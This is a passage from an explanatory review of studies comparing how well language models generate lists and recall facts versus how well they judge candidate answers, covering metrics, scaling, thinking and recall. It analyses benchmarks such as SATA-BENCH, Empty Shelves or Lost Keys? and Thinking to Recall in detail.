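Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' weakness lies in enumeration, but the experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. A program beats the same model's judging by 0.24 to 0.40, so applying the rule to individual words is also a serious weakness. The model processes words as tokens, so it could define a double letter correctly and still fail to tell whether "ribbon" has one. Python reads words letter by letter, so the program takes over this checking as well as the listing.

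The prompt also stated each rule outright, so the models only had to translate a sentence into code. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a model could work out the rule from examples, an experiment they say would show where the ability ends. When a short rule exists, asking a model of any size for the rule is plainly better than asking for the list, but no short program lists the synonyms of a word or the papers on a topic.

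### Other prompts, for listing and for judging

A single badly worded prompt could also produce a gap. Chen and colleagues tried four listing prompts on the 14B model, which scored 0.475, 0.572, 0.571 and 0.460. With the best prompt, the gap fell from 0.286 to 0.189. Rewording the request for test suites had a larger effect, with the suites accepting between 29% and 51% of correct programs depending on the wording.

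Changing the prompt's wording therefore shifted the 14B model's listing score by up to 0.11, whereas the 72B model, which is five times as large, scored within 0.01 of the 14B model. Only the 14B model was tested with the new prompts, so nobody knows whether a better prompt would help larger models more, and small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little.

All four comparisons used the same judging prompt, but the choice of prompt matters too, and an experiment with a different purpose shows how much. Chen and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning causes the gap by teaching models to keep their answers short. They gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B the same plain-text prompt with three sample tasks, and also ran the tuned version in its usual chat format.

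| Version of the 7B model | Words per list | Listing F1 | F1 of a random list of that length | Judging F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 8.50 | 0.384 | 0.41 | 0.521 | 0.138 |
| Tuned, plain text | 6.78 | 0.382 | 0.38 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| Tuned, chat format | 5.49 | 0.417 | 0.34 | 0.516 | 0.100 |

In the main experiment, the tuned model had a listing score of 0.405 and a gap of 0.252. In the chat format, it listed about as well, but its gap was only 0.100, almost entirely because its judging score fell from 0.657 to 0.516. A poor choice of judging prompt can therefore shrink the gap.

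The column for random lists is not in the paper. If $m$ of $L$ words are right, a list of $k$ words picked at random contains $km/L$ right ones on average, which gives

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2km}{L(k+m)}$$

The true sets average 4.89 words out of 15, so a random list of 8.5 words scores about 0.41. Given the same prompt, neither the base model nor the tuned model did better than that. Saying yes to every word scores about 0.49, and their judging was not much better than that.

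The base and tuned versions had almost equal listing scores, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that tuning is not the source of the gap. But two models that both perform close to chance will have similar scores whatever tuning does. By the same rough arithmetic, the base model's longer lists covered about 53% of the right words and the tuned model's about 46%. Tuning may therefore have shortened the lists and lowered coverage, which was the original worry, while higher precision kept F1 about the same.

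### Difference, ratio and chance

Even with the prompts and formats fixed, the effect of size depends on how the two scores are compared. The table compares them in three ways for the main word-list results. The second and third rows are calculated from the published F1 scores.

| Comparison | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging F1 minus listing F1 | 0.340 | 0.252 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
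| Listing F1 as a share of judging F1 | 43% | 62% | 62% | 63% |
| Listing shortfall from 1, divided by judging shortfall | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

By the first measure, the gap narrows before 7B and then widens slightly. By the second, listing catches up with judging a lot before 7B and hardly at all afterwards. By the third, the gap is wider in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones, because judging came closer to a perfect score than listing did. The gap does not close by any of the three measures, but no single measure is the correct one, so anyone claiming that the gap narrows or widens with size needs to say which they used.

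A model that listed all 15 words and said yes to every question would have no gap and a ratio of 100%, so none of the three measures would show that it was failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Even the 72B model's listing score is no higher than it would get by listing every word, but its lists still have some value, because a random list of five words would score only 0.33. When a third of the candidates are right, F1 favours very long lists, and a model that tries to be selective loses that advantage.

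Accuracy and F1 also rank the 3B and 7B models differently as judges. Balanced accuracy would be a better measure, but the paper does not report it.

The appendix gives the approximate share of true words that each of the three larger models accepted (95%, 97% and 98%), so their balanced accuracy can be estimated. Combined with overall accuracy, these shares suggest that the models wrongly accepted about 37%, 20% and 16% of the false words. Balanced accuracy would then be 0.79 at 7B, 0.88 at 14B and 0.91 at 72B, with the improvement coming mainly from accepting fewer false words. The 3B model's balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.87. Its low F1 suggests that most of its errors were rejections of true words, which would put it near the bottom of that range and make the 7B model the better judge after all.

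### The mix of candidates

A judging score describes a judge and a set of candidates together. Suppose a share $b$ of the candidates is right, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right ones and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The precision of its accepted set is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

The table applies this to one judge, which always accepts 80% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones.

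| Share of candidates that are right | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 63%, as in the pool of programs | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 50%, as in the synonym questions | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One third, as in the word lists | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The last row is closest to writing a list from memory, since almost every word in the language is a wrong answer to a question about synonyms. A model could apply the same standard in both tasks, score 0.80 at judging, and still write a very imprecise list. Chen and colleagues make this point too, so to isolate how much worse models do when they write a set, they use only the word and number lists, where both tasks have the same candidates in the same proportions.

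Harder wrong candidates have a similar effect. If half the candidates are right but the wrong ones are convincing enough that the judge accepts 40% of them instead of 20%, its F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.73. F1 would fall by the same amount if the wrong candidates stayed easy but only a third of all candidates were right, so a researcher can't tell from F1 alone which change caused the fall.

*UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, is an extreme case. For three of the four models that supplied answers, an automated judge rejected every answer, and human reviewers agreed every time. The judge therefore scored perfectly on these models, even though it may be unable to recognise a correct answer. The fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced one correct answer. The judge and the reviewers agreed on 92% of its answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.468.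 *UQ* also reports that the gap between producing and judging widens with a model's capability, though the trend is noisy and capability is not the same as parameter count.

The comparison also depends on which models wrote the candidate programs. Chen and colleagues took theirs from two Qwen2.5 models, so Qwen's test suites were checking code in a familiar style. They later collected 1,781 correct programs from three other model families. The 14B model's test suites that accepted the reference solution wrongly rejected 1.0% of correct programs in the original pool and 6.4% in the new one. The original pool therefore made Qwen's test suites look somewhat better than they would on other models' code. It may also have made judging harder, since judges tend to accept more wrong solutions from models similar to themselves. Both effects would make the measured gap smaller than it should be, although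 nobody has repeated the judging test on the second pool.

### Select all that apply

Multiple-choice questions with several right answers can test the word-list results on more realistic material. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 such questions about legal documents, news, biomedical papers and other texts. The questions have 3 to 15 options each and about 3.6 right answers on average. As with the word lists, the model can see every candidate and has to return all the right ones.

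OpenAI's o3, the best of 27 models, selected exactly the right set of options on 41.8% of the questions. Almost all the models chose too few. The clearest comparison by size is between two versions of Llama 3.1.

| Model | Exactly right | Precision | Coverage | Options chosen, compared with the right number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | 1.12 too few |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2% | 86.2% | 75.3% | 0.39 too few |

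The larger model was slightly less precise, and nearly all its advantage came from leaving out fewer right answers. This fits the idea that larger models make better lists largely because they don't stop too early. The pattern did not hold across Anthropic's Claude 3 models. From Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, precision rose from 83.6% to 87.0% while coverage fell from 80.2% to 77.2%, and the share of exactly right answers hardly changed. Anthropic does not disclose the sizes of these models.

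In a test on three models, telling a model how many options were right raised the average share of perfect answers from 33% to 54%. Giving only the average number of right options per question across the benchmark lowered the share to 27%. Guessing can't explain the gain, because a question with nine options and three right answers still has 84 possible sets of three. The models could evidently identify the options most likely to be right fairly well, but not judge how many to select.

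Telling the models to examine each option in turn did not help. This seems to conflict with the 72B result on the word lists, where writing a verdict for every word closed the gap. One difference is that the models in *SATA-BENCH* were already prompted to reason before answering, so the extra instruction could add less.

Xu and colleagues also compared three ways of getting a set of answers from smaller models. The first reads the probability of each option's letter at a single point and keeps every option above a threshold. The second asks a separate yes/no question about each option. The third, Choice Funnel, selects the most likely option, removes it from the question and repeats until "none of the above" is the most likely choice or an option's probability crosses a threshold. It also corrects for a model's bias towards particular letters. The table shows the share of questions for which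 each method produced exactly the right set.

| Model | One pass | Separate yes/no questions | Choice Funnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | 3.0% | 25.5% | 29.3% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 11.3% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Mistral 8B | 14.7% | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.3% | 25.6% | 27.8% |

Judging each option separately beat the single pass for all five models, though by very different amounts. Choosing options one after another beat judging. This is a form of listing, because each choice depends on the earlier ones and the model has to decide when to stop. So judging does not always beat listing when the candidates are visible, and which one does better can depend on how the list is extracted.

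The measure favours Choice Funnel because an answer counts only if every option is right, and errors accumulate when each option is judged separately. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlap, Choice Funnel still led for four of the five models, but Llama 3 8B did slightly better with separate questions. The models are too close in size, and come from too many families, to show whether the result changes with parameter count.

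### Whether the two scores should match at all

Some researchers measure whether a model's production and judgement of answers agree, instead of counting right answers. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calculated the correlation, across all candidate answers, between how likely the model was to produce an answer and how strongly it preferred "yes" when asked whether that answer was correct. Gemma 2 2B, for example, strongly prefers "yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but is unlikely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal".

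On questions about categories such as this one, the correlation was 0.76. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 when the researchers reworded the prompts, so consistency is as sensitive to wording as the word-list gap is. They tested only 2B and 3B models, so the results don't show whether the same is true of larger ones.

More agreement doesn't have to mean more ability. Rodriguez and colleagues trained the models to rank candidates in the same order in both tasks. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the correlation across right answers rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the gap narrowed because both abilities got worse. The model accepted only 40% of the right answers, down from 64%, and ranked them much lower when producing answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a related problem in ten leading models. After they corrected each test for chance agreement, the models that agreed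 more with their own earlier output also reproduced more of the medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

Even an ideal model's scores for listing and judging would not match when a question has several right answers, because those answers have to share the probability. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. There are seven, so a model can't produce all of them with a probability above one in seven, but it should say yes when asked whether each one is a noble gas. Oganesson will have a very low probability because people rarely mention it.

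Their solution is to compare two probabilities: how often the model gives an answer when asked for a right one, and how often it gives the same answer when asked for a wrong one. Under some assumptions about a consistent speaker, they prove that

$$\frac{\text{probability that the answer is right}}{\text{probability that it is wrong}} = \frac{p_{\text{asked for right}}}{p_{\text{asked for wrong}}} \times r$$

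where $r$ compares how readily the speaker picks that answer in the two situations. They assume it is close to 1. Suppose a model names oganesson with probability 0.001 when asked for a noble gas, and 0.00001 when asked for something that isn't one. The ratio is 100 to 1 in favour of oganesson. If the figures for hydrogen are 0.01 and 0.05, the ratio is 1 to 5. Hydrogen is ten times as likely to appear as an answer, but the corrected score puts oganesson far ahead.

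Correcting for frequency improved the scores without any training. When Gemma 2 9B named members of a category, the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 67% to 81%. On an instruction-following task, that chance rose from 58% to 81% with a simpler correction, which subtracts how common the text is in general. So some of what looks like missing knowledge when a model produces answers is only a preference for common ones. The corrected scores also agreed better with the models' judgments in most cases, but on coding problems the simpler correction reduced the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22. The effect of size remains unknown because the models, which had 9B and 31B parameters, mostly did different tasks.

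This correction requires access to a model's probabilities, and using probabilities instead of prompting can change the trend with size. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) compares the two methods on the same models. Ranking candidate answers by probability improved only weakly as models grew and gained little from instruction tuning, while prompting improved sharply with both. A model's top two choices mostly had similar probabilities, so small changes could reverse their order. A study that used one method to measure producing and the other to measure judging could find a gap that grows with size even if the underlying knowledge grew equally in both.

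## Whether missing answers are stored, and whether thinking brings them out

When a model answers from memory and leaves out a correct answer, either its weights do not contain that answer or it failed to recall it. Adding parameters should help when the answer isn't stored, because storage capacity grows with size. When the answer is stored, letting the model think before it responds might be enough. Tests of factual knowledge show that both problems are common and that recall failures make up a growing share of errors as models get larger.

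### Ten questions about each fact

To separate the two problems, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. The model sees the article's opening, cut off just before Paterson's name, and either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name. Four more questions omit the article. Two differently worded *direct* questions ask for the bassist, named second in the text, and two *reverse* questions ask for the band, named first. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these, with four options each.

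Each model answered every question eight times. If $g$ is the share of its answers to a question that were right, leaving out the few that the grader could not classify, then

$$\text{encoded: } \max(g_1, g_2) > 0.5, \qquad \text{known: } \min(g_3, g_4, g_5, g_6) > 0.5$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are for the questions with the article, and $g_3$ to $g_6$ for the direct and reverse questions without it. A fact that is encoded but not known counts as a recall failure. The researchers tested encoding only with thinking switched off, so that a model had less chance to work out the missing name from other facts. They tested knowledge both with and without thinking.

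Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and graded the answers. That could favour Google's models, but GPT-5's grades on a sample of the same answers matched Gemini's 98.2% of the time.

### One success in two against four in four

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two questions, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. This difference in scoring always makes recall look worse than storage, even when all the questions are equally hard. For example, if a model has a 90% chance of passing each question and its results are independent, it will count as having encoded $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts but as knowing only $0.9^4 = 66\%$ of them. Real results for the same fact are correlated, so the effect is smaller in practice.

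Calderon and colleagues chose these criteria because, they argue, reproducing a fact once is enough to show that it is stored, whereas dependable recall should not vary with the wording or direction of a question. This is reasonable, but it means that many "recall failures" are facts the model can produce when asked in the usual direction. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded. Requiring the reverse questions as well lowers this to 65%, raising the failure rate from 17% to 35%.

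The wording of a question mattered much less than its direction. Average scores did not differ significantly between questions that copied the article's phrasing and more naturally worded ones. For some facts, a model could still answer correctly in one wording and incorrectly in the other.

The encoding test also gives the model more help than an ordinary question does. It includes the opening of an article, which averages 116 words and, in the band example, mentions the band's city, its founding year and the other members. These details may help the model recall the bassist, or occasionally guess his name, though the researchers tried to exclude answers that were easy to guess.

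### Storage and recall by size

The table shows how many facts fell into each group. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled | Recalled without thinking, as a share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 24% |
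| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 74% |

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had neither encoded nor worked out by thinking fell from 85% at 1B to 23% at 27B. Without thinking, recall failures rose from about 13% of all facts at 1B to 40% at both 12B and 27B. With thinking, they peaked at 33% at 12B. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts, but without thinking they still failed to recall 34% and 26% of the facts.

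Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve its recall. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) say more mildly that scaling improves storage more than access.

Larger models recall a greater share of the facts they encode. In the last column of the table, the Gemma models recalled 6% of their encoded facts at 1B and 47% at 27B. Larger models have more recall failures partly because they store more facts, even though they are more likely to recall any given one. Recall improved for both well-known and obscure facts, so the gain is not due to larger models storing easier facts. From 4B to 27B, recall of encoded facts rose from 33% to 57% on the fifth of facts from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, and from 18% to 33% on the fifth from the least-viewed pages.

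Rare facts are harder to recall even when a model has stored them. GPT-5 had stored 98.4% of the facts from popular pages and 90.7% of those from unpopular ones, a difference of 8 points. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 77.8% of the popular ones but only 52.9% of the rare ones, a difference of 25 points. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue that the difficulty with rare facts is now mainly one of recall, whereas earlier research attributed it to limited capacity.

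That seems right for the strongest models and this set of facts. It does not hold for small models, since Gemma 3 4B had encoded only 32% of the rare facts. Developers also tend to feature Wikipedia prominently in training data, so the nearly complete storage of these facts is weak evidence that models store more obscure material, such as the 32 papers on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

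### Questions asked in reverse

In 2024 Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. The multiple-choice questions test whether such a model can at least recognise the answer. Each figure below is the share of encoded facts for which the model passed both wordings.

| Model | Direct, choosing | Direct, producing | Reverse, choosing | Reverse, producing |
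|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.9% | 35.4% | 33.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.6% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.8% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.0% | 90.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.4% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 81.2% |

All six models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but four of the six did better on reverse questions when they could choose from options. On reverse questions, the 1B model scored 17 points higher when choosing an answer than when producing one. This gap grew to 30 points at 12B, fell to 21 at 27B, and was smaller still in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On direct questions, it was never more than about 10 points.

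Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn the link between two names in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them. A simpler explanation is that the answer options change the task. When "Love and Money" is an option, the model can start from the band and check whether Paterson was its bassist, which is the order in which the names appeared in training. The fact must be stored, but it could be stored in only one direction. This explanation would also account for why judging answers can be easier than producing them in general, since a candidate answer is a cue that an open question lacks.

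The scores for choosing are probably somewhat too high, because a model that consistently favours one option for a bad reason, such as a familiar name, will be right on about one question in four. Random guessing has less effect, since a model must answer correctly at least five times out of eight to pass a question, and a guessing model would do so less than 3% of the time. Fully correcting for lucky but consistent choices cuts the lead on reverse questions to about 14, 25 and 16 points at 4B, 12B and 27B, and removes it at 1B. On direct questions, the lead shrinks to less than 2 points or disappears at all four sizes.

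Some of the wrong options are also easy to reject. Friends Again is one option for the reverse question about Paterson, but it appears in the question as the band his new bandmates came from, so a reader who had never heard of either band could rule it out.

### Right answers that a thousand samples miss

A model can also hold information about an answer that it neither writes nor reliably endorses. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such *hidden knowledge* in three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Each model sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and the researchers scored every distinct answer in three main ways:

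- the probability that the model writes the answer;
- the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct;
- the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is correct.

The study measured knowledge as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. With two right answers and four wrong ones, there were eight pairs to rank. Ranking by the probability of writing each answer got three pairs right, ranking by the probability of "True" got five, and the probe got all eight.

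The same order held in general. Asking the model to judge answers always ranked them better than using the probability of the model writing them, which is the usual gap between judging and producing. The probe beat the best of the other methods by a relative average of 40%. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, although the two models are nearly the same size.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the candidates. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

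These cases limit what repeated sampling can achieve. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose the best of 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to any set of samples that lacked it. The probe could therefore have identified the right answer on another 8% of questions if the models had generated it.

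However, the researchers trained the probe on right and wrong answers to about 2,000 other questions of the same kinds, so its results are not the model's own judgement. The probe's success shows that the activations contain useful information, but the model may have no way to use that information when asked whether an answer is correct. In the Volvo example, Gemma was equally likely to say "True" to "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The method also takes so much computation that the researchers did not try larger models, so we don't know whether larger models have less hidden knowledge.

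### What thinking recovers

Thinking brings out many of the facts that models store but don't recall at once. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the model did not otherwise recall, but less than 20% of the facts that it had not encoded.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it raised the share of encoded facts recalled by 26 percentage points for rare facts and 16 for popular ones. It added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between those two question types to 2 points.

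Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps the model recall the fact itself. They also consider two other explanations. Thinking could make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. But more variety would not make a model consistently right, and models trained to think became more likely to be right nearly every time, as well as at least once. Thinking could also let the model deduce the answer from other facts. But deduction should matter less for simple facts like these, and it should also help with facts that the model hasn't stored.

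The difference between encoded and other facts is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model lacking a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it. A model has probably also learned its encoded facts better, so any kind of help would raise more of them above the 50% line.

The Gemma 3 models were not trained to think, so the researchers told them to reason step by step. This recovered about 4% of the encoded but unknown facts at 1B, 11% at 4B, 18% at 12B and 21% at 27B, calculated from the published shares. In the three larger models, it raised the chance that at least one of eight answers was right, but made the answers less consistent. The benefit of thinking grew with size in this family, though it stayed well below the benefit in models trained to think. The Qwen3.5 results from Pan and colleagues, on questions with two documented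 answers, follow the same trend.

### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

It is not obvious why thinking should help with questions that need no reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can run with thinking on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions and measured how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this score for every model and nearly doubled it in some cases. The gain often grew with the number of samples. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts was probably not the main reason thinking helped.

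Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation, regardless of the text's content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On the harder of two question sets, SimpleQA Verified, accuracy for a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. On the easier set, EntityQuestions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Using the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into thinking mode does not explain the whole gain.

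With its real thinking, the model averaged 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler seems to account for most of the gain in single answers. But over many samples, filler fell clearly short of real thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

The content of the thinking matters too, because related facts can help a model produce the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla. When it thought first, it listed the kings in order and reached the right answer, Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off and gave it only the first nine kings, and it still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

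They repeated this across both question sets, removing any statement that revealed the answer. A short list of the remaining facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking, even with thinking switched off, and did much better than filler text of similar length.

When a model tries to recall related facts, it may invent them. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each thinking trace. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference arises because harder questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

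Keeping only the thinking with correct facts raised average accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But that method depends on web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer directly.

### Thinking compared with a larger model

The table uses the Wikipedia results to compare thinking with moving to a larger model in the same family. It gives the share of all facts that each model knew. The third column counts facts known either with or without thinking, which slightly overstates performance with thinking on, because thinking makes models lose a few facts.

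| Smaller model | Without thinking | With or without thinking | Larger model, without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.5% | 14.6% | 23.8% (12B) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.1% | 36.8% (27B) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.5% | 57.3% | 66.1% (GPT-4.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 64.8% | 66.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.8% | 67.3% | 61.8% (GPT-5) |

For Gemma and GPT-4.1, which the researchers only prompted to reason, the larger model without thinking did better than the smaller one with it. For the models trained to think, using a larger model and turning on thinking helped about equally, and GPT-5 mini with thinking did better than GPT-5 without it. For the closed models, these results measure the effect of moving up a product tier rather than adding a given number of parameters.

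Thinking can replace added parameters only for facts that the smaller model has already stored, because it rarely supplies facts that the model hasn't. GPT-5 mini had encoded 82.8% of the facts, while GPT-5 had encoded 95.3%. With thinking, GPT-5 knew up to 84.1%, well ahead of the smaller model.

*Thinking to Recall* found that less capable models gain more from thinking. This is compatible with the rising benefit in Gemma because the two findings use different measures. Gekhman and colleagues express the gain as a percentage of the score without thinking, and a low score is easy to raise by a large percentage. From 4B to 27B, Gemma's proportional gain fell from 39% to 24%, while the share of recall failures that thinking fixed rose from 11% to 21%.

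### Word lists and test suites with thinking

On the word lists, thinking solves a different problem, because the model can already see every candidate. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking set to "low". The table compares these results with the same models' results without thinking.

| Test | Model | Thinking | Listing or test-suite F1 | Judging F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
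| Word lists | GPT-5.1 | Off | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.259 |
| | | On | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.008 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.080 |
| | | On | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.035 |
| Code | GPT-5.1 | Off | 0.558 | 0.867 | 0.309 |
| | | On | 0.477 | 0.918 | 0.441 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 0.650 | 0.924 | 0.274 |
| | | On | 0.864 | 0.960 | 0.096 |

With thinking, GPT-5.1's word-list gap became too small to distinguish from zero, and Claude's fell by more than half. No increase in size among the open models narrowed the gap nearly as much. Qwen2.5's listing score rose by 0.22 from 3B to 72B, while thinking raised GPT-5.1's by 0.30.

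Chen and colleagues think the models used the extra text to apply the rule to each word in turn. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-72B's gap disappeared without any thinking when it had to write yes or no beside every word. Thinking may simply lead a model to check each word without being told to. It may also let the model spell words out letter by letter, which would help explain why judging improved as well.

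The results on code were mixed. With thinking, Claude's test suites accepted 79% of the correct solutions, up from 49%, and the gap clearly shrank but did not close. GPT-5.1's suites accepted 32%, down from 39%. The test had only 80 problems, so this drop could be chance, and the safest conclusion is that thinking did not help GPT-5.1 here.

Unlike the word lists, a test suite has no stated rule that the model can apply to each candidate. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking gave GPT-5.1 more opportunity to invent requirements. They tried only the "low" thinking setting, and more thinking might change the result.

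They did not repeat the synonym test with thinking, so it is unknown whether thinking would close the gap on lists that a model must write from memory. Pan and colleagues found gains of at most 4.4 points on lists of two, which suggests that thinking would help much less with lists written from memory than with visible words.

### More samples and more effort

Besides thinking, a model can use more computation by writing the same list many times, but this did not close the gap. Sixteen pooled word lists from Qwen2.5-72B still missed 16% of the right words. If the lists were independent and every right word had a 25% chance of appearing in each, the pool would have contained 99% of the right words. Many of the missing words must therefore have had a much smaller chance, so the model kept leaving out the same words.

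The same thing happens with facts, as with the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. Repeated sampling draws from the same probabilities, but thinking changes them because each word the model writes affects what comes next. This is why 100 attempts with thinking produced correct answers that 100 attempts without it did not.

However, more thinking barely helped the models that Davidson and colleagues tested on facts such as share prices and lottery numbers when the effort setting was raised from "low" to "medium". Davidson and colleagues compared two amounts of thinking, whereas Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with none, so their finding doesn't contradict the other results. If a little thinking already provides most of the benefit, as the experiments with filler suggest, going from "low" to "medium" would add little.

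The facts were also different. Thinking about a king's predecessors can lead a model to his name, but few related facts would lead it to the winning lottery numbers for a given day. The models may not have stored many of those numbers, in which case thinking could not have recovered them.

How a model thinks may matter more than how long it thinks. *Thinking to Recall* used meaningless text to measure the effect of length. Developers mostly train thinking on mathematics and code. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions and concludes that they do not do their best thinking for recall by default. Telling them to think step by step improved recall, although mathematics and coding need no such instruction. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers also improved recall, so training may help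 models produce some stored facts that they now fail to recall, without added parameters.
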